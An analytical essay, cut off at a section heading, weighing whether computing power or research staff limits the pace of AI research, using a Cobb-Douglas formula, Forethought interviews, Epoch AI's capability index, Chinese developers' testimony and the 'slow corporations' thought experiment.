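# Whether computing power or research staff limits the pace of AI research

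## What AI research uses and what it means for one input to limit it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called laboratories. Their research to improve these models depends on two inputs, people and computing power. People think of changes and write code for them, lately with the help of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks such as programming with little supervision. Specialised chips then run experiments that show whether a change works. The work the chips do is called compute. Both inputs are scarce and expensive, and people in the field disagree about which one sets the pace of research.

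Whether computing power or research staff limits progress matters to a laboratory choosing between hiring and buying chips, and to forecasts of what happens when AI takes over much of the research. Adding many AI systems doing research could speed progress a great deal if good research work is in short supply, but they would mostly wait for the same machines if chips are.

One view is that compute limits progress, because laboratories have more ideas worth testing than chips to test them on. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five current or former staff of leading AI companies, quotes a researcher who described a backlog of runs. A rival view is that researchers limit progress, because better ideas and better-designed experiments would get far more out of the same chips, a possibility that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks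 Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defends at length. Others blame coordination and waiting time, which would hold back a laboratory however many chips and people it had.

### One idea on its way through a laboratory

One of the eight researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each word of a text to the other words. Sparse attention saves computation by making only some of these comparisons.

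Such a project starts with a proposal for which comparisons the model could skip without getting worse. This step takes people but hardly any chips, and it seems to take little time. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed planning and choosing hypotheses, but their accounts suggest that both are quick compared with carrying out an idea.

The next step is writing the code. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow, and those who had risen to planning and managing research still did a lot of it. In 2024 this step used almost only human time. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic has since handed a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Those systems run on chips, so coding now uses compute as well as people.

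The team next runs a small test, training one small model with the change and another without it, then comparing them. This requires few chips. Researchers interviewed by Forethought said that small tests are standard practice and usually take longer to code than to run. Teams also find most of their bugs at this size, when a failed run wastes little computing power.

People have to interpret the result, which is hard because a disappointing score may mean that the idea is bad or that the code is wrong. One of Owen's interviewees raised this worry about AI agents, asking whether to give up on a method when an agent reports that it failed, or to suspect the agent. Another said that the worst bugs produce no error message, only mathematically wrong results. Skill in choosing which experiments are worth running and in interpreting their results is called research taste.

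If the small test looks good, the team repeats it on larger models, which requires mainly computing power rather than staff time. This is necessary because some methods behave differently at different sizes. One researcher told Forethought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A team that tried it only on the smallest models could have discarded one of the field's most useful techniques. The largest of these tests, called near-frontier experiments, use a sizeable fraction of the compute it took to train the best current model.

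Changes that survive testing go into the final training run, which produces the model that customers get. This step depends overwhelmingly on chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on why researchers experiment before a run like this, when a mistake might only be discovered halfway through: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

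Two people in the same laboratory can disagree about what limits their work and both be right. One may lack the time to debug a small test, while the other is waiting in a queue for chips to run a large one.

### What counts as compute and what counts as labour

Denain and Wu (2026) argue in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the popular division of AI companies' chip use into training models and serving customers obscures most of the work that falls under training. Companies also run experiments of many sizes, generate synthetic data (training material written by models), and train models that they never release. At the three companies in the study, final training runs took between a tenth and a quarter of spending on compute for research and development.

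Research compute is all the chip time that a laboratory spends on developing models rather than serving customers. It includes experiment compute, which is used to test ideas and excludes the final runs of released models, and the compute that runs AI agents doing research. Training compute is the computation used in a single finished model's own training run. Research compute and training compute can move in opposite directions. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI likely used more compute to develop it when experiments are included.

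Published figures seldom reflect these distinctions cleanly. They also tend to be in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips used for experiments sit idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs. Spending figures therefore make experiment compute look more plentiful than it is.

Research labour also differs from headcount. Headcount is the number of people on the payroll, including sales and customer support staff unless a source separates them. Research labour is the thinking and coding that goes into research, by people or by AI, adjusted for quality. It can change a lot while headcount stays the same. Forethought's essay on bottlenecks cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good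 as a laboratory's best instead of its median one. Headcount can also grow faster than research labour, because people in large groups get in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers therefore yields less than twice the progress, and economists treat this loss as a parallelisation penalty.

AI agents further complicate the distinction between labour and compute, because they are labour that runs on compute. A chip running an agent isn't available to run experiments or serve customers. A laboratory can therefore now adjust, to some extent, how much of each input it has by reassigning chips.

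### A simple formula

The simplest way to write down how the two inputs combine is one that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

pace of progress = (research labour)^a × (experiment compute)^(1−a)

Both inputs are measured in multiples of today's amount, so today's pace is 1. The weight of labour, a, is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, doubling the researchers' output while the chips stay the same raises the pace to 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Doubling only the chips has the same effect, and doubling both raises the pace to 2.

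People in the field disagree about the weights. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports a guess by a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. In the formula, that implies a weight of 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for labour, though the remark does not separate experiments from final training runs. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute, 0.55 to 0.45. Both sets of weights are informed guesses, and nobody has measured them directly.

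The formula also assumes an answer to the open question of how well one input can replace the other. Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without more of the other, and Kwa's example is left and right shoes. They are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, like butter and margarine. The formula falls between these two cases. With a at 0.5, a laboratory that lost half its chips could keep its pace by doubling its research labour, and one that lost nine tenths of them would need ten times the labour. Whether this is possible in practice depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from the records of four laboratories. The formula also simplifies by ignoring that ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy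 ones.

### Four meanings of "binding"

Someone who calls compute the binding constraint on AI research, or the bottleneck, may be making any one of these claims:

(a) The ceiling claim is that more research labour would add nothing, because the chips already run all the experiments they can. In a milder version, extra labour helps for a while, but progress cannot exceed some maximum speed without more chips.

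(b) The percentage claim: one percent more compute would add more to the pace than one percent more labour.

(c) The dollar claim: an extra dollar would add more if the laboratory spent it on compute than if it spent it on people.

(d) The historical claim: growth in compute explains most of the progress so far.

The same four claims can be made about labour. Some of them can easily be true while others are false, as an invented laboratory shows. The laboratory follows the formula with Greenblatt's weights, and pays $100 million a year for research staff and $300 million for experiment compute. Over the past year its research labour grew by half and its compute tripled, which is the current growth rate Kwa gives for compute.

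The ceiling claim is false for this laboratory, because under the formula more of either input always raises the pace. Labour is the tighter constraint by the percentage test, because one percent more labour raises the pace by about 0.55 percent, compared with 0.45 percent for compute. It is also the tighter constraint by the dollar test, and by a wider margin. An extra $1 million buys either one percent more labour, which raises the pace by 0.55 percent, or a third of a percent more compute, which raises it by 0.15 percent. But compute accounts for roughly 70 percent of the past rise in pace, measured in logarithms, because tripling the chips multiplied the pace by 1.64, while the growth in labour multiplied it by 1.25.

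If the two bills were swapped, so that staff cost $300 million and chips $100 million, the laboratory would still be short of labour in the percentage sense, because nothing about the research would have changed. But the extra $1 million would now add 0.45 percent to the pace if spent on chips and 0.18 percent if spent on staff, so the laboratory would be short of compute in the dollar sense.

We should be especially wary of inferring any of the other claims from the historical one. An input may have grown fastest because it was the easiest to buy. In that case, the record will show compute driving progress even at a laboratory whose main difficulty was finding good researchers.

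The ceiling claim is the strongest of the four and, in its strict form, the easiest to refute. Kwa shows this with a similar case, the split between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code is useless without a matching amount of other work. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it, so they would want only twice as much code. Anthropic reported eight times as much code per contributor in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the extra code is useful, coding and other work cannot be strict complements, though Kwa concedes that some of it may be padding or barely useful.

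### Software progress, total progress and a way to score them

The formula describes the pace of software progress, which is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods. Total progress also includes the gains a laboratory gets by training a model with more compute. Compute therefore contributes to total progress through both the experiments that find better methods and the size of the training runs that use them. Someone who credits AI's advance to compute may be thinking only of the training runs, and we can infer little from that about whether experiments are short of chips.

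Faster research work speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI tools were making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast by April 2026, while overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress. Larger training runs and more spending on data account for the rest. Even if all research labour had become 1.6 times as fast, algorithmic progress would be only 1.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights. If algorithms account for 70 percent of overall progress, overall progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast.

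To check claims like these against events, one needs a measure of how good models are that does not itself depend on how much labour or compute went into them. The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale of general capability that combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. No model has taken every test, and old tests stop being informative once models score close to full marks. The index gets round this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the rule:

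expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A benchmark's slope measures how sharply scores rise around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not training compute or release dates.

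According to Epoch AI, the best available models have gained 14 points a year on this scale since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those points reflect total progress, so isolating software progress also requires knowing how much training compute each model used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the scale, uses it to estimate how fast algorithms are improving.

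Using points per year as the "pace" in the formula also assumes that a point means as much at 160 as it did at 130. METR made a similar assumption in November 2026 when it reported that Anthropic's models had been gaining points at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* relates. Those points came from Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic has included internal benchmarks in its scores, so *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns against comparing them directly with Epoch AI's public ones. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and may overstate how much the models have improved, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

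## The case that compute limits progress

### Ideas waiting for chips

People who think compute sets the pace start from the fact that machine learning is experimental. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change will improve a model, so they have to test it. Ideas are easy to come up with but training runs are expensive, so researchers have more proposals than they can test. According to Inference Magazine, the most important thing to understand about automating AI research is that laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, not researchers.

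Suppose a laboratory's researchers propose 100 experiments a week and its chips can complete only 20. If the laboratory doubles its research staff, it will have 200 proposals a week but still only 20 results, and everyone will wait longer for their experiments to run.

This argument assumes that the laboratory can't tell good proposals from bad ones before running them. If it picks blindly, having 200 proposals instead of 100 doesn't make the 20 experiments it runs any more valuable. If it could rank all the proposals in advance, the best 20 of 200 would beat the best 20 of 100, by an amount that depends on how unequal the ideas are. With values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average experiment would improve only from about 90 to 95. But if ideas that are twice as valuable are a quarter as common, which is one example of a power law, the average would rise by about 41 percent. One researcher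 Forethought interviewed thought that the value of experiments probably does follow a power law. So the queue argument becomes much weaker as researchers get better at judging untested ideas.

People who think compute limits progress can accept that better judgement helps. Tom Davidson, who doesn't share their view, sets out how they would reply in Forethought's essay on bottlenecks. More thinking would get more out of the chips, but only until every experiment is about as well designed as it can be. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would then slow down. This would be worse if the best ideas also took the most compute to test, as Josephson concludes they do in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, based on research at the University of Chicago.

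### Forethought's interviews

The most detailed testimony from inside the laboratories is a set of interviews held in March 2024, which Forethought published in March 2025. The five interviewees considered an imaginary company in which 30 digital copies replace each employee. Each copy has that person's skills and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much thinking for research. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate. The copies run on additional chips, so they take no compute away from experiments.

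The interviewers first asked each researcher to recall a real project that took at least a month and estimate how quickly the imaginary company would have finished it. They then asked how long the company would need to make progress that normally takes three, ten or thirty years, though some researchers answered for other periods.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Time needed for a given amount of normal progress | Speed-up this implies |
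|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months | about 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times |

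Forethought summarised the answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times and stressed how unsure the researchers were. Even a 20-fold speed-up is small next to a 900-fold increase in labour. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, labour's weight would be only 0.10 if that increase doubled the pace of progress, and 0.44 if it made progress 20 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed 0.55. The calculation slightly understates labour's weight, because it ignores the parallelisation penalty and because the researchers were estimating total progress, which also depends on larger training runs.

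Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. For this reason, the one who described a backlog of runs thought abundant labour would not bring enormous speed-ups. Another saw room for improvement almost everywhere, from the choice of training data to numerical precision, but said each change would still need compute for testing. A third expected the company to use up the easy advances and then get less and less from better algorithms unless it also got more chips. Researcher 4's figures follow the same pattern, with the first three years' worth of progress coming ten times as fast, but ten years' worth coming only about three times as fast.

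The interviewees disagreed most about how much more the extra labour could get out of the same chips. Researcher 3 thought that eliminating bugs would make experiments two to five times as fast and that running them at smaller sizes would make them ten times as fast. Researcher 3 also thought that allocating chips and people better might speed up a whole project by a factor of 10 to 100, but was very unsure of that range. Researcher 5 estimated the same three gains at 5 percent, 15 to 20 percent and 5 percent respectively.

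These numbers reflect different views of how well laboratories already work. One interviewee believed that human companies lose a great deal to poor communication and to teams doing work of doubtful value, which a company of AI workers might avoid. Others thought that laboratories already use their chips efficiently, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose the next experiment. One said that planning experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". One researcher made an exception for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, which they considered more short of talent than of compute.

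The interviews are better evidence about the imaginary company than about a real one. Anyone told to assume 900 times as much labour will look for whatever else is scarce, and Forethought attributes the claim that chips were already holding up experiments to only one of the five interviewees. Forethought also found this small sample through its own professional contacts. It considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress, which makes their emphasis on a bottleneck somewhat stronger evidence. But their answers may not have been fully independent. One interviewee said that AI improving itself through software alone "just sounds terrifying", and so was glad to hear that others had named compute as a bottleneck.

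Since March 2024, AI agents have begun to write much of the code that used to hold up small experiments, so more of those experiments should now be waiting for chips. Running the agents also takes chips, a demand that the scenario left out. Both changes make compute scarcer relative to labour. But laboratories also have far more compute. If research compute has tripled every year, the rate that Kwa gives for the present, it is now roughly fifteen times what it was when Forethought asked its questions.

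### The argument from other industries

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reached a similar conclusion without asking researchers. In early 2025, they argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* against the idea that AI could keep improving its own algorithms, faster and faster, on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this was about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. Erdil and Barnett think research also needs data from experiments, and that effort and data are probably complements.

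The argument relies partly on evidence from the wider economy, where inputs are often complements. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Researchers have also already automated much of their programming, first with ready-made software libraries and lately with language models, without causing an explosive increase in discoveries.

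In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with Erdil at Epoch AI before they founded the automation company Mechanize, said that older kinds of software improved by about 30 percent a year, roughly in step with hardware. AI algorithms began to improve faster when the compute used for AI began to grow faster. New methods tend to come from laboratories with many chips rather than from universities. Many major methods were ways of using hardware better. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets chips process a text in parallel.

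The inference from manufacturing is the easiest part to attack. Davidson, in Forethought's essay, objects that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise it by several orders of magnitude. Economists also tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. They can also try out an idea on a small model first, which has no clear equivalent in a washing machine factory. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7 for AI research, but they don't show that thinking can replace experiments altogether. Davidson suspects that the two are mild complements.

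Growth rates are weak evidence for a different reason. When compute and research staff grow together, it is hard to tell which one caused the progress, as Davidson noted in the discussion of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a Forethought paper. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If only compute mattered, each doubling of compute would have brought 0.85 doublings of efficiency, and if only staff mattered, each doubling of staff would have brought 1.3. Neither number is implausible, so these figures can't show which input caused the progress.

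Better models may also lead to more compute, since they attract the money that buys more chips. Discoveries cluster in laboratories with many chips, but this is weak evidence that compute limits progress, because those laboratories can also hire the strongest researchers. Some of their ideas also came from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, a component of the transformer that draws heavily on earlier work in computer vision.

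Patel also objected that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that complementarity allows for this, because "either one can be the bottleneck", and a badly run laboratory can waste its chips. He is right, but complementarity alone doesn't show which input is scarce today. That depends on which has grown more slowly, and at OpenAI in those years it was staff. If the two are complements, this should have made researchers scarcer relative to chips. The argument supports the compute view much better for a future in which AI multiplies research labour faster than the supply of chips can grow.

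Researchers' own guesses don't settle the question either. Patel cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which AI researchers said that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third of their usual progress. In the formula, that gives compute a weight of about 0.32, while the Gemini researcher's guess gives it 0.7. If the inputs were complements, the weight of compute should be highest when chips are scarcest, but here it is lowest. The guesses may be rough, or they may be about different things. The Gemini researcher was talking about a whole programme, whereas someone who imagines losing most of their own chips may, as Erdil pointed out, still be counting on what others learn with theirs.

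Ho and Whitfill would like to see an experiment that randomly assigns compute budgets to researchers and measures how much each discovers. Besiroglu said that some laboratories already give several teams different amounts of compute and staff for the same kind of work. As far as he knew, none had published the results.

### Developers short of chips

Chinese developers come closer to a real test of whether compute limits progress, because American export controls restrict their access to the best chips but not their hiring. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 percent, according to Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026). He said OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to its next generation of models, while serving customers took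 up most of Alibaba's. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at the summit described American computing infrastructure as 10 to 100 times as large as China's.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors at an online meeting in May 2026 that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," according to minutes cited in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. A transcript spread online in July, though DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine. In it, Liang blames the lack of chips for weaker models, fewer experiments and even difficulty in keeping the best specialists, according to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026). He also says that talent is not the bottleneck and that DeepSeek buys every chip it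 can find at a reasonable price, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*.

Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA* reports that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute. If those companies triple their compute every year, they had DeepSeek's present amount about 2.7 years ago, so DeepSeek is closer to them than its compute alone would suggest. Skilful researchers may explain part of the difference. But a follower also needs fewer experiments, because it can see from the leaders' successes which directions are worth trying. American officials and companies also suspect Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models.

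Liang's other answers at the same meeting complicate his diagnosis. In selected exchanges from The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he said that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He was speaking of continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training, which he considered the central unsolved problem. He said DeepSeek had many promising ideas for it but had not yet made any of them work. Half of its core researchers were labelling training data. He said that time limited the labelling, rather than money or chips, although elsewhere in the meeting he called it too expensive. Compute does limit free exploration, even at DeepSeek. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, staff may spend about half their working time on their own projects, but only if chips are available.

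Both men had reasons to emphasise the shortage of chips. A shortage caused by Washington is a more comfortable explanation for lagging behind than a shortage of talent. Liang was also speaking to investors, whose money might help to close a gap in resources. In July 2024 he had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that innovation in China lacked confidence and skill in organising talent rather than capital, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liang Wenfeng*. The two statements are compatible, since export controls can leave a company with money and no chips to buy, but his emphasis had clearly changed.

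There are also reasons to believe him. DeepSeek had become famous for doing well with few chips, so admitting that it badly needed more did not help its reputation. He also does not seem to have intended the remarks for the public. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round days after the remarks went viral.

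I would give the Chinese testimony much less weight when judging OpenAI or Anthropic. It comes from companies that can hire engineers freely but cannot buy all the chips they want, so one would expect compute to be their scarcer input. Much of it also concerns compute in general rather than compute for research specifically. Lin's researchers lacked compute because customers had priority, and Liang's most detailed figures, the 50,000 Nvidia chips or 200,000 Huawei chips he thought a giant model would require, were for a training run.

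### If staff double and chips do not

In its strict form, the compute view predicts that a laboratory that doubles its research staff but adds no chips will progress no faster. Milder forms predict some gain. Doubling research labour raises the pace by about 23 percent with the Gemini researcher's weights, by 7 to 36 percent with the weights implied by Forethought's interviews, and by 46 percent with Greenblatt's weights. Because of the parallelisation penalty, these figures are upper limits on the gain from doubling staff.

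If a laboratory doubled its research staff without adding chips, some of the effects should be visible inside the laboratory before they show up in its models. Each researcher would have half as many chips, and proposals would wait longer or be turned down more often. New staff would drift towards work that needs little compute, such as small tests, fine-tuning and preparing data. Heavy chip use would not show that compute limits progress, since a laboratory can also keep its chips busy with mediocre experiments.

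The laboratory would also have to track progress for long enough, because new researchers might speed it up at first by fixing wasteful experiments, even if the compute view were right. People who hold that view expect the gain to run out once the waste is gone. They would be wrong if the larger staff kept finding ways, year after year, to learn more from the same chips.

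## The case that researchers limit progress

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's essay on bottlenecks that research staff will keep finding ways to learn more from the same chips. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, reach a similar conclusion in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They argue by imagining companies whose employees think more slowly or more quickly than people do.

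Those who hold this view accept that chips are scarce and that researchers queue for them, but argue that what a laboratory learns from an hour of chip time depends heavily on who decides how to use it.

### How better research saves chip time

Davidson starts from the premise that compute matters because experiments use it. A laboratory can therefore run more experiments on the same chips if it reduces the compute that each one takes. If it halves that compute, it can run twice as many.

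Of the ways researchers can save compute, choosing better experiments probably has the most room for improvement. In an interview quoted in the online debate about *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), Sholto Douglas said that many researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue. A team has to guess from small tests whether a gain will hold in larger models, because some changes that help small models harm large ones. A researcher who guesses right more often wastes less compute on ideas that fail. Douglas's remark can also support the view that computing power is the limit, since long lists of ideas suggest that researchers are waiting for chips.

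A simpler way to save chip time is to stop bad runs early. If someone notices halfway through a run that it is not working, another experiment can use the remaining time. This takes attention and some judgement, because a good method may also start slowly.

A training run with a hidden bug uses as much computing power as a sound one, so catching bugs before launch matters. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe a typical laboratory in which each team makes one small training run a week. With more labour, the teams could check their code more thoroughly before each run.

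Engineers can also make the code run faster, for instance by cutting the time that chips spend waiting for data. Every later experiment that uses the code then needs less computing time.

Testing at a smaller scale saves the most compute per experiment, if the result still holds for large models. Clever design can make small tests more useful, for example by measuring something that changes visibly in a small model before the ability itself appears in a large one. Researchers disagree about how small a test can be before it becomes useless.

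A laboratory can also work on methods that need little compute, such as scaffolding, the software around a finished model that gives it tools or breaks a task into steps. Davidson thinks there are several routes to better AI and that a laboratory with abundant labour needs only one of them to be open. Lifland similarly expects AI companies with vast amounts of labour to move towards research that depends less on experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives this as one of his reasons to expect faster progress than his own model predicts. But methods that need little compute may lead to smaller improvements, which might explain why laboratories don't already concentrate on them.

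### Twice the results from the same chips

A hypothetical example shows how such savings combine. A team has 12,000 chip-hours a week and each experiment takes 600, so it runs 20 experiments. Bugs ruin four, and a quarter of the other 16 lead to improvements, which gives the team four useful results a week. The team then makes four changes without getting more chips.

| Change | Before | After | Useful results multiplied by |
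|---|---|---|---|
| Make the code faster | 600 chip-hours per run | 500 | 1.20 |
| Stop a third of the unsuccessful sound runs halfway | 500 chip-hours per run on average | 450 | 1.11 |
| Catch half the bugs before launch | 1 run in 5 ruined | 1 in 10 | 1.13 |
| Choose better ideas | 1 sound run in 4 useful | 1 in 3 | 1.33 |

The team now runs about 27 experiments a week, of which 24 are sound and eight are useful. It has doubled its results, although no single change added more than a third.

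Most of these savings eventually run out. A team that made no mistakes and chose only successful ideas would get 24 useful results from 24 runs of 500 chip-hours each. To improve further, it would need more valuable ideas or runs that use fewer chip-hours.

The example also leaves open how much labour the changes take, which is the point in dispute. If the team achieved them by doubling its research labour, a shortage of labour was severely limiting its progress. If it needed ten times the labour, labour's weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula would be only 0.3, as the Gemini researcher's guess also implies.

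### Companies with slow employees

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading laboratory | A leading laboratory's after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
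| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time | 10 million years | 10 million years | 10 million years |

The different working times stand for different speeds of thought. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The number of chips varies only to keep total chip time equal. Readers are supposed to ignore practical problems such as spreading one training run over 500 million chips.

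The argument assumes that SlowCorp would make much less progress than NormalCorp with the same chip time. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output.

It then adds the premise that there is nothing special about the amount of labour laboratories have today. If moving up from SlowCorp to NormalCorp helps a great deal, a similar move up from NormalCorp should help about as much. The move to AutomatedCorp is at least similar in size, since its increase in staff is ten times as large to allow for the losses in large teams. On this argument, AutomatedCorp should progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

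In a discussion of Davidson's essay, Greenblatt also suggested imagining a company with all of OpenAI's resources, including its chips, but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people. The best of these aliens is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guessed that this company might be ten times slower than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose employees thought ten times faster than OpenAI's and were all as good as its best should be at least ten times faster.

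### Does it follow that more labour would help?

The alien company would almost certainly be slower, but that doesn't show that extra labour would help OpenAI. A taxi firm with ten cars and ten drivers would make half as many trips if five drivers left, but hiring five more wouldn't increase the number of trips. The argument therefore depends on the premise of symmetry, that if having fewer researchers slows progress, having more speeds it up.

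Greenblatt argues that it would be a strange coincidence if labour stopped being useful at exactly the level of today's human researchers. Aliens who think more slowly than humans could conclude from their own laboratories that faster thinkers would hardly help, and they would be wrong. We should suspect that we would be making the same mistake if we concluded this about our own laboratories, unless we have an independent reason to think that we are closer to the limit than they are.

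Laboratories try to balance what they spend on people and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare these inputs to the land and water used to grow wheat. A farm that loses 99 percent of its water loses most of its harvest, but a hundred times as much water wouldn't help much. They doubt that this asymmetry matters a great deal for AI, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition model of 2012, without either input becoming useless. They also point out that companies effectively can't pay for employees who think much faster, so the present level of labour is hardly a carefully chosen optimum.

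A participant in the debate about the essay objected that laboratories had years to adapt to the growth in compute, which weakens the historical part of this defence. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and its researchers would not know how to use them with today's methods. If they had always been slow, they would have developed training runs that finish in a day and software that tests thousands of settings automatically. SlowCorp would still lag behind NormalCorp, but by less. Some of the tenfold slowdown that Greenblatt guessed would therefore come from the sudden change, and that part is little evidence of how useful additional labour would be.

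Davidson answered the alien example differently. The aliens would be too slow to write code for all the experiments their chips could run, so they wouldn't ask for more chips. Researchers at real laboratories do ask for more, which is evidence that compute is scarcer for them than for the aliens. Davidson considered this reply incomplete, because the aliens might still use spare chips to search automatically through model designs or to run every test at large scale. He called the alien example probably the strongest argument against the version of the compute view that stresses near-frontier experiments, but not a devastating one.

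Speeding staff up is much more likely to help as much as slowing them down hurts when the change is small. If a laboratory would lose 4 percent of its progress when its staff worked 10 percent more slowly, it would probably gain about 4 percent when they worked 10 percent faster, unless it were balanced as exactly as the taxi firm. But a laboratory with a long queue of equally promising experiments might lose almost nothing from such a slowdown. We would learn more about the present shortage by finding out the effect of a 10 percent slowdown than by guessing the effect of making employees 50 times slower, though the smaller change is less useful for forecasting what AI researchers could do.

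### Numbers, speed and quality

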